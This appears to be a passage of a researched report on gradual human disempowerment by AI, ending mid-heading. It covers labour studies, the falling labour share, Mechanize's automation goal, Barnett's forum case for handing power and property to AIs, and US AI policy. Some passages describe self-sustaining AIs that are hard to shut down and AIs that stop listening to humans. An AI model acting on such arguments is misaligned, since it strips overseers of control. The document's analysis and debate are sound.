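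The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for disruption across the whole US economy by tracking the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers report that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady, whereas large-scale automation should have reduced it. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but this faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The researchers said their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss smaller effects.

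The think tank EIG (2025) reached a similar conclusion in August. Unemployment was rising among the workers most exposed to AI, but it was rising faster among the least exposed.

In the same month, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen released the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations had held steady.

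Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is the difference between where the first group is and where it would be if it had kept pace with the second:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

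Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with 15% lower in July 2025 by the same measure. This was mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more young people left or lost their jobs. Base pay had changed in much the same way in exposed jobs as in others.

The decline was also concentrated in jobs where people handed tasks over to Claude. Young people's employment didn't fall in the same way in jobs where people mainly used Claude for help with their own work. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously affect the two kinds of jobs differently.

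| Study | Who is in the data | What it compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, to December 2024 | Chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that promote chatbots with those that don't | Effects that reach both groups equally, and anything AI agents did later |
| Yale Budget Lab | The US workforce, for 33 months after ChatGPT's release | The mix of occupations with earlier periods of technological change | Harm to a small group |
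| EIG | US workers in five groups by exposure | Unemployment in each group | Young people who never got a first job in an exposed occupation |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, to June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | Other causes that affect young office workers |

These results conflict less than the headlines suggested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a sharp fall in their employment barely affects the total.

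### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms cancel plans to expand, and people looking for a first job suffer most because they depend on new openings. If the firms that employ programmers and analysts cut back more than others, young people in jobs exposed to AI would fare worse than other workers even if nobody used AI.

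Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 17.9 percentage points without the adjustment and 17.8 with it. But they measured sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so the test may miss what happened in offices. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

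Over-hiring could produce the same pattern, since many companies took on more office staff during the pandemic than they needed and may have been correcting the mistake since. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment in exposed jobs well below its pre-pandemic level, which over-hiring doesn't explain. The gap also remains without technology firms, where the hiring boom was especially well known.

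Education is a bigger problem for the study. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap from about 18 points to 9. Perhaps the pandemic harmed the education of the people who would have filled these jobs. But AI may also be best at the knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the true figure could be inside or outside this range.

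ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative, since the firms in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, which was within the margin of error. The direction was the same in both, but the national effect may have been much smaller than the payroll data suggest.

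In their Danish data, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. If chatbots were doing the juniors' work, those workplaces should have reduced junior employment most. Something else may have caused the decline, at least in Denmark up to 2024. Or employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they used it themselves. David Duvenaud had predicted hiring freezes of this kind, and comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would not detect them.

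### The evidence in 2026

Researchers at Anthropic, whose chief executive had started the argument, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, though they saw hints that hiring of younger people had slowed. In July, according to Fortune (2026), the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.

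A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and suggested that AI might be partly responsible. It also cited personnel managers who said AI's effects appeared mainly in merged roles and in posts they chose not to fill. But a review published by Brookings called claims of harm to particular groups premature. AI has plausibly made it somewhat harder for young people to start certain careers, but nobody has measured by how much.

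### From lost jobs to lost leverage

Even a firm answer about young workers would not tell us much about gradual disempowerment. The January 2025 paper's argument depends on a lasting fall in both the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, and workers' power to win concessions by refusing to work. Unemployment can rise in one group without either happening. If firms hire fewer junior lawyers and pay senior ones more, the labour share may not change, and a strike by senior lawyers would do as much damage as before. The labour share could also fall while everyone had a job, if pay kept growing more slowly than the economy's output.

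A rough calculation shows how little the young workers' gap could matter to the total. Suppose that 22- to 25-year-olds hold 10% of jobs, that 57% of those jobs are in the exposed occupations, as in the ADP data for late 2022, and that employment there is 19% too low:

$$0.10 \times 0.57 \times 0.19 \approx 0.011$$

That is about 1% of all jobs. If these people would have earned average pay, and employers kept all of that money, a labour share of 53% would be about 0.6 percentage points lower. The real effect must be smaller, since young people earn less than average and some of them found other work.

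The labour share itself has fallen much further than that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series showed the share for the third quarter 1.6% below its level a year earlier. (This is 1.6% of the share, so a little under one percentage point.)

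A broader measure shows a similar pattern. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year 2026 could be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Some of the remaining income goes to self-employed people, who work for their money too, and some covers taxes on production and the replacement of worn-out equipment, so the Tax Foundation, a think tank that studies taxes, objects to commentary that treats all of it as going to owners of capital. For its own series, the Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. The level of the labour share depends heavily on definitions, so its direction over time is more informative.

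The US labour share was falling long before generative AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Popular Information, a newsletter, gives 63.9% for early 2000. The January paper started from a labour share that had held at about 60% for a century, but by this measure the share had fallen some ten points before AI agents were in wide use. GDN Online mentions weaker trade unions and globalisation as causes.

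### What lowered the labour share in 2026

The Bureau's figures make it possible to see where the recent fall came from. The labour share is hourly pay divided by the value of what an hour of work produces, and that value is output per hour times its price. In the business sector, over the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 3.5%, output per hour by 2.1% and prices by 4.7%. The new labour share as a fraction of the old one was therefore:

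$$\frac{1.035}{1.021 \times 1.047} \approx 0.97$$

This is a fall of about 3%. The November data show a smaller fall, 1.8%, for the slightly narrower nonfarm sector. If AI had been replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect output per hour to jump and hours worked to fall. But output per hour in nonfarm business grew at almost exactly its average rate since 1947, and hours rose slightly. The unusual changes were that prices rose about twice as fast as in 2025 and pay rose more slowly. Most of this looks like the result of wages not keeping up with inflation.

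AI could still be part of the reason wages failed to match it. Someone who fears replacement may not ask for a raise, and an employer who expects to need fewer people has less reason to offer one. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, partly credits greater use of AI for the rise in productivity that has accompanied workers' shrinking share. The national totals can't confirm or rule out either effect. It would help to know whether the labour share has fallen fastest in the industries that use AI most, and whether unions there win less when they strike than they did a few years ago.

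The 2025 version of the Danish study found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, and that little of this gain reached their pay. Employers may have kept the rest, as one would expect if workers had little bargaining power. But this is weak evidence, because 3% is not much to bargain over and wages often take years to adjust.

The long decline also allows a test of a later step in the argument. If people lose political influence when the economy pays them a smaller share, the United States should have seen some of that loss since 2001. The test is imperfect, because AI played almost no part for most of that period and a labour share of 53% is still far from zero. But if researchers found that governments had become no less responsive to workers over those years, it would count against the idea that influence declines steadily with the labour share. Even then, influence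 could hold up until most people's work was no longer needed and then collapse.

### An audience for the thesis

The job debate supplied very little evidence for gradual disempowerment in 2025. The payroll study is good evidence that something went wrong for young people in jobs exposed to AI, and moderate evidence that AI contributed. But new technology has often closed off some careers without ending people's influence over society, so we should expect a result like this whether or not the disempowerment thesis is true. The labour share is more relevant to the thesis, but its record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025 was not reported until January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so it cannot have caused any of the interest in 2025.

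The debate over job losses probably contributed more by supplying an audience for the disempowerment argument. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, respondents were seven times as likely to name jobs as their greatest worry as to name disempowerment. Someone who already fears for their job need only ask who will listen to people whose work nobody needs to arrive at the 2025 argument. Amodei made that connection in the May interview. It is much harder to show how many readers made it too, since Huang's reply and the ABC report were about employment.

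The debate over job losses did not start the discussion of gradual disempowerment among specialists. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues and the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem both came out before Amodei gave his warning. The debate could still have brought new readers to the idea from the summer of 2025 onwards.

Amodei later softened his message. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him in May 2026 as changing the narrative. His five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it has not failed. But if interest in gradual disempowerment had depended mainly on fear of imminent mass unemployment, it should have faded as the job market stayed fairly calm. CBS News still published a long article on the subject in October 2026, three months after McCrory's essay.

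## Companies that said they aim to automate all work, and the reactions

Six weeks before Dario Amodei warned about job losses, the researchers Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), published on 17 April, they wrote that they would produce what was needed for "the full automation of the economy".

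A statement like this is evidence that people intend to automate all work, but it doesn't show that they can. Founders may have good commercial reasons to promise this whether or not it ever happens. But the intention still matters to the 2025 argument. Kulveit and colleagues described a process that can happen without anyone wanting its result, and a natural reply is that people would stop it before it went that far. That reply is weaker if some capable people, backed by investors, want nearly all of it to happen.

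### The launch of Mechanize

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI trends and that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. Their backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* also lists Jeff Dean, then one of Google's most senior AI scientists.

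The founders thought that AI would create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, not by acting as "geniuses in a data center" (a dig at a phrase of Amodei's). Existing models were too unreliable for this and could not carry out long plans, so Mechanize would build simulated workplaces in which models could practise. An AI agent would get an inbox, a web browser, a messaging app and a task, and would improve over many attempts through reinforcement learning.

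To show how large the market was, the founders added up everyone's wages, which came to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. This is an upper limit on revenue, not a forecast, since competition between AI suppliers would push their prices far below what people now earn. The sales pitch was that AI companies could take in money now paid as wages, and in the January paper the loss of those wages is the first step towards disempowerment.

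According to *You Better Mechanize*, a critique of the launch, the founders told Patel in an interview that they did not expect an AI able to do everything a remote worker does until around 2040 to 2045.

### The quarrel over Epoch AI

The loudest critics were people worried about AI safety. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quotes Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu a "traitor". Others suspected that Epoch's research had been contributing to more powerful models all along. One of Epoch's directors, quoted in Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*, wrote sarcastically that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday.

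The founders' move shows how closely measuring AI is tied to improving it. A test that reveals where models fail helps regulators judge risk and also helps a company like Mechanize decide which training to sell. The move doesn't show that Epoch's figures were wrong or slanted, but anyone who had helped Epoch believing that its work mainly promoted caution about AI had some reason to feel misled.

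*You Better Mechanize* found the decision consistent with the founders' beliefs. If AGI is decades away, teaching models routine office work mostly gives people useful services sooner, but if it is close, the same training data could help make AI more generally capable and leave less time to prepare. The critique also noted that Besiroglu and Erdil seemed very happy in the interview to let AI systems control almost all resources and the future.

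Asked what people would live on, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI could not perform. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to automate all work, and Barnett had argued in an earlier article that AGI could push wages below what a person needs to survive. Besiroglu also said that people have income besides wages, from rents, dividends and government welfare.

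In June, a New York Times reporter visited the company. In the version The Star printed, *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), the reporter recalled that most technology executives used to have "the decency to lie" about replacing workers and talked about helpful assistants instead.

### What Mechanize has done since

Mechanize began with software because a program can check whether code works. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) describes each training environment as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the agent has done the job. One engineer builds each environment in about a week, mostly spent making the grader fair and hard to cheat.

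At that speed, 35 people doing nothing else would finish about 1,800 environments a year. The US government's O\*NET database has more than 900 occupations, so that would be roughly two per occupation, and an agent needs far more than two to learn a profession. The company's method is much too slow for its goal unless AI learns to build the environments too, or skills from programming carry over to other work.

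In May 2026 it released a harder test, which gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. The Chinese news site ifeng described the test in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队* (2026) and noted that Mechanize's website still gave full automation as the company's long-term aim. Mechanize's February job advertisement, *Junior Software Engineer* (2026), stated the same goal. It invited applications from people with no more than two years' experience, the group whose job prospects had worsened most.

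Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation before Google began talks with it in the summer of 2026. Google wanted to hire some of its staff and license its technology in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. The deal was complete by 12 September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, more than a dozen engineers had reportedly moved there too, and Guive Assadi was running what remained of Mechanize.

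Google was paying to improve its coding models, which had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The price is good evidence that Mechanize was useful for that, but almost no evidence that it could have automated nursing or law. Nothing suggests that Google adopted the founders' aim of automating all work when it took on the staff.

### Older aims and the memos of April 2025

OpenAI had published a comparable goal in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This definition does not cover all work, and a system can outperform people without replacing them. But employers who can buy better work for less money have an obvious reason to replace people, and the charter does not say how people would keep their influence if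 that happened.

In late 2024, Artisan, a startup that sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, later admitted that the company had wanted to provoke people and did not want anyone to stop hiring, and Artisan was recruiting people itself. The slogan is therefore weak evidence that Artisan even intended to replace human workers, but it shows that an AI company thought it could win customers by insulting their employees.

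In April 2025 two established companies announced policies that they or others called "AI-first". On 7 April Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked for more staff. On 28 April Luis von Ahn of the language-learning app Duolingo told employees that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Managers at both companies now had to justify hiring a person instead of having to justify using AI, though neither company planned to remove people altogether.

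Duolingo's users were furious, and some announced that they were deleting the app. Within a month von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what employees did, and that the company was hiring as fast as before. He clearly changed how he described the policy, though it is less clear that he changed the policy itself. Even so, the company responded quickly to pressure from customers it depends on, and Jedlička accuses disempowerment writers of leaving out this kind of pressure.

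In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It also mostly stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

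Klarna is one of the few public cases of a firm that gave work to AI and then returned some of it to people, and the episode did not ruin the company. It shows that managers can still reverse the decision when AI does the job worse. But the January argument is about a time when AI does the job as well for less money, and Klarna kept the assistant for most enquiries.

Replacing workers completely is also easier to sell than to deliver. One commenter on *You Better Mechanize*, who worked at a software company, reported that investors pushed hard for AI agents whether or not they made sense, and preferred a cheap substitute for an employee to a tool that made the employee better. If so, we should expect founders to promise full automation even when they are building something more modest, and each further promise adds little evidence about what they are building.

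### How writers on disempowerment used these statements

David Krueger's list of ten ways to explain gradual disempowerment begins with "We're replacing people with AI". He wrote that when he speaks in public he often returns to the "more-or-less explicit goal" of many AI companies and researchers, which is to automate all human labour. He pairs it with Elon Musk's remark that humanity is a "bootloader" for AI. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do.)

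Quoting a company appeals to speakers because one quotation can show that it wants to replace people. Explaining how institutions drift when they stop needing people takes longer, and an audience may not believe it. But the phrase "many AI companies" overstates the case if it means that many have said so in public. Mechanize said it outright, OpenAI's charter implies much of it, and Shopify and Duolingo said something much weaker.

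The quotation also makes gradual disempowerment sound like somebody's plan, so a listener could conclude that stopping the companies responsible would be enough to prevent it. According to the paper Krueger co-wrote, competition would keep pushing firms to replace people even if every founder with such a plan gave up.

The Shopify memo, the Mechanize launch and the Duolingo memo all appeared within three weeks, shortly before David Duvenaud's essay in The Guardian. They came too late to influence the January paper, but they could have made readers more willing to take the essay seriously. They added little evidence about the danger beyond OpenAI's charter, which had been public since 2018, and probably mattered mainly because they drew attention to an intention that companies already had.

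### The argument that full automation is inevitable

On 6 October, the founders of Mechanize answered their critics in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). It argues that nobody can prevent full automation and that nobody should want to.

The founders first argue that people don't choose the order in which they discover technologies. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet when Cortés reached Mexico, they too had irrigation, street grids, taxes and a standing army. The founders also argue that attempts to hold back a technology with large and unique advantages tend to fail. The US government gave up most of its restrictions on strong encryption within a few years, and several countries built nuclear weapons despite treaties against them. The founders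 accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but note that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

They then compare a person with a better vacuum cleaner, who still has to be there, to a thousand robots that can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to office work. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, the job gets done at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. The limit disappears only when no human tasks remain, so a firm that has automated most of a job has a strong incentive to automate the rest.

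This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about competition, though the founders welcome the outcome. The agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because the founders had an interest in the conclusion (the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply) and had read many of the same forums as their critics.

The history supports a narrower claim than the one in the title. Simultaneous discoveries show that an invention is difficult to ban once it is within reach, but not that people have no say in how they use it. Countries built nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since 1945, and the world has far fewer warheads than it had in the 1980s. The founders themselves acknowledge that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology's use. Whether AI gradually disempowers people depends on how it is used, and specifically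 on who owns it, which decisions it may make, and what people can still veto.

Luke Drago, who co-founded the startup Workshop Labs, made a similar point in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. In another discussion of the essay, a commenter said that a car must stop eventually, but its passengers would rather the driver brake than hit a wall. The founders cannot easily dismiss this point, because they justify their company by arguing that automating sooner would bring cures for diseases sooner. If a difference of a few years can save that many lives, it could also be valuable to spend a few years preparing.

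In support of the second claim, the founders say they expect automation to bring great wealth, longer lives, and perhaps the end of chronic pain. They say almost nothing about how people who no longer work would keep any influence over the economy that supports them. In another essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), they complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument they could respond to. But there was such a text for gradual disempowerment, and one of the founders had already replied to it.

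### Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment

Barnett posted that reply in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on 30 January 2025, two days after the paper came out and eleven weeks before Mechanize launched. He asked whether it would be bad for people to lose power gradually and peacefully, and did not deny that they would lose it.

Barnett compared humans to the aristocracy, which lost influence as industry grew. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing, and everyone else was mostly better off. In the same way, people could trade with AI systems that have different goals, and both sides could gain. Barnett also thought that AIs might matter morally in their own right. He argued that, if so, we should want them to flourish, much as we want children to grow up and pursue their own lives.

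Barnett had held parts of this view for some time. In April 2024, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected that "disempowerment" could describe both a world in which people live very well on less than 1% of all income and far worse worlds. But in 2023 he had described the "tale of AI doom" he considered most likely, in which people retire, give AIs all the real power while keeping their titles, and eventually find that the AIs have stopped listening. He wrote that this "would also be very bad".

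When a critic quoted the passage after the October essay, Barnett replied that he had chosen his words poorly. He said he objected to AIs taking power by force, but thought a voluntary transfer of power through law and commerce would probably be good, or at least neutral, and hoped he was working to enable one. This is a stronger statement of intent than anything in the launch announcement, because it shows that at least one founder was aiming for a peaceful version of human disempowerment as well as for automation.

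### Would people have anything to trade?

Another forum user, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer AIs that were better than them at almost everything. As far as work is concerned, this is a very good objection, because trade doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on. Economists can answer that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at every task, since the better one still benefits from concentrating on what it does best. But if an AI can do an accountant's job for $1 an hour, no client has a reason to pay the accountant much more than that, which is too little to live on.

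Barnett answered that people in an automated economy could live comfortably without working by owning land, businesses and shares, as retired people do on savings, investments and state pensions.

Turner replied that AIs would manage capital better than people and would end up owning all of it. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AIs own 1%. People spend some of their returns, so their capital grows by 5% a year, while the AIs' capital grows by 10%. After a century people own just under half. After two centuries the ratio of human to AI capital is

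$$\frac{99}{1} \times \left(\frac{1.05}{1.10}\right)^{200} \approx 0.009$$

and people own less than 1%. But their capital has also grown about 17,000-fold. The numbers are invented, but they show that Turner and Barnett could both be right. People could lose nearly all their relative power and still be enormously rich, provided that the things they need do not become scarce and the law goes on protecting what they own.

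People could also narrow the gap by paying AIs to manage their money, as savers already pay fund managers. If AIs could not own anything, there would be no gap, because every return would belong to a human. But Barnett wants AIs to have the right to own property. He writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he would be happy to bring even unaligned AIs into the legal system and grant them some control of the future. Turner's objection therefore applies to the arrangement Barnett defends on moral grounds.

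Turner doubted that human laws could bind a superintelligence, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have used a legal system to keep people out of their habitats. Barnett had argued, much as Tyler Cowen soon would, that individuals are already weak compared with society, and that a shared legal order protects them. This fairly describes how rights work among people who need one another's cooperation, but it is less reassuring for groups whose cooperation nobody needs. Colonial courts enforced contracts between settlers while settlers took land from Indigenous peoples. AIs could likewise keep strict property rules among themselves without extending them to us.

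A simpler weakness in the comparison with retirement is that most retired people spent decades earning what they live on. Barnett expected people without investments to rely on charity, welfare, relatives, or the few jobs where customers prefer a person, perhaps childcare. He thought an automated economy would be rich enough to support them easily. Someone who turned 20 after full automation would have had no chance to save, and would have to hope that whoever controlled the wealth agreed to support them.

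## The US policy record and hopes for a coordinated slowdown

The founders of Mechanize argued that nobody could prevent full automation. A firm can't prevent it alone, and a country that tried might fall behind its rivals, so the best hope of stopping it is probably an agreement among governments. In 2025 the US government, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies, made clear that it preferred to race. If competition makes people delegate to AI, anyone who gave up on an agreement that year had good reason to think gradual disempowerment more likely.

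### What would make an agreement hold

Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to limit the decisions AI may make. If both do, each scores 3, and if neither does, each scores 2. If only one limits AI, it scores 1 and its rival scores 4. Each country scores higher without limits whatever the other chooses, so neither limits AI and each scores 2, although both would prefer 3.

A treaty can change this if the countries can catch each other cheating. Let *d* be the chance of catching a cheat, and suppose the other country then drops its own limits, which leaves both with 2. On average, cheating is worth

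$$4(1-d) + 2d = 4 - 2d$$

which is less than 3 if *d* is above one half. With these invented scores, the treaty would hold as long as each country could catch the other more than half the time. That is a lot to ask. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a ministry where officials study an AI's proposals looks much like one where they sign them unread.

In his August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud discussed an idea of Carl Shulman's for solving this problem. If the United States and China could both inspect an AI system and confirm that it had no secret loyalties, they could give it the military power to enforce their agreement. Duvenaud called better coordination mechanisms "a big part of avoiding doom", provided people develop them before they lose much more power. (The phrase "may be our best bet" is the interviewers' heading for this part of the conversation, not his.)

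He also warned that such mechanisms could backfire, because AI systems would use them more easily than people do. He expected that at least once a month somebody would try to set up a self-supporting AI, for instance by giving it a bitcoin wallet and telling it to make money. If those systems could coordinate, they might be very hard to shut down. On balance, he would probably still develop the technology faster.

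Leaders would also need a reason to accept costly limits. Duvenaud was working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, on language models trained only on text from before a date such as 1930. Researchers can test how well such a model predicts the 1940s, then use the same method to forecast the future. If the method worked, rival governments could use a model they both trusted to predict what would happen without a deal.

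Some of Duvenaud's co-authors were trying to build a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", which might give negotiators something to measure. Duvenaud thought this would be difficult. For example, a treaty could require people to receive at least 10% of GDP, but hybrids of humans and AI might win the legal right to count as people. The figure would then look high enough even though most of the money went to machines.

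He was gloomier about national politics. He told Wiblin that voters would keep electing politicians who promised to protect jobs and keep humans in the loop, but that those promises would keep failing because competition would constrain whichever party won. If he is right, a change of president should make little difference in the long run, and one administration's policies are weak evidence of the long-term direction.

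### From the January orders to the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). One was the October 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.

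*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), signed three days after Biden's order was revoked, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy. The old reporting rule would not have stopped a company from handing its purchasing to an AI system, so losing it mattered more for dangers that show up in safety tests than for gradual disempowerment.

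Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* opens with his best-known line, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

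Vance also promised that AI "will never replace human beings", and thought that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. A government that believes AI will never replace people has no reason to negotiate limits on replacing them. Nine weeks after Vance's remarks, Mechanize announced its plan to automate all work.

The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, while more than 60 governments, including China's, signed it, as Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported. The declaration did not propose a slowdown, so refusing to sign it did not mean rejecting one. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the text was very short and covered wider access to AI, labour markets, sustainability and cooperation. It included few concrete actions, one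 of which was a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague.

The two governments also refused for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. The British wanted more from it, and a spokesperson complained that it was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

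The Paris summit did damage the expectation that such meetings would eventually produce a serious agreement. The first summit, in Britain in 2023, had been about safety, but the official documents in Paris barely mentioned it, and people who worried about losing control of AI discussed that risk at side events. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

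In its action plan, published on 23 July, the White House argued that the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", Construction Dive reported. It opposed giving federal AI money to states whose rules would waste it, but said the government should also leave states free to pass "prudent laws". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government. The plan could therefore encourage companies to delegate to AI but not require them to.

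Several headings in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* are about spreading AI faster in the economy, in government and in the Department of Defense. Others are about investing in interpretability, control and robustness, and in ways of evaluating AI systems. This research helps mostly against takeover and misuse. A government that funds it while pushing every department to adopt AI could make a takeover less likely and gradual disempowerment more likely. This is the best reason in the 2025 record to think that US policy favoured this threat model in particular.

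### Congress, California and a petition

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have frozen state regulation of AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz offered to shorten the freeze to five years and exempt certain laws, according to CFO Dive, but the compromise failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*).

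The Senate's version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving their share of $42 billion for broadband. Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks on the right and left. These figures come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the side of Maria Cantwell, the Democratic senator who co-sponsored the amendment.

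The vote is good evidence for Petr Jedlička's complaint that writers on disempowerment underrate resistance, since politicians who agree on little else joined to stop the freeze. But the senators were preserving the option of regulating more later, not voting for a slowdown. Cantwell wanted states to be able, for example, to fight robocalls and deepfakes and to pass safety laws for self-driving vehicles, and she wanted a national framework that would "accelerate" American leadership in AI.

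California used that option on 29 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Gradual disempowerment has no single incident, so a company could comply with the law while its products took over the work of more and more offices.

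In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement's list of concerns begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends with extinction. So at least some people who feared disempowerment were still asking for coordination, and for much more of it. But even under a perfect ban, gradual disempowerment could still happen, because AI far short of superintelligence can replace a worker if it is cheap enough.

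### The December order on state laws

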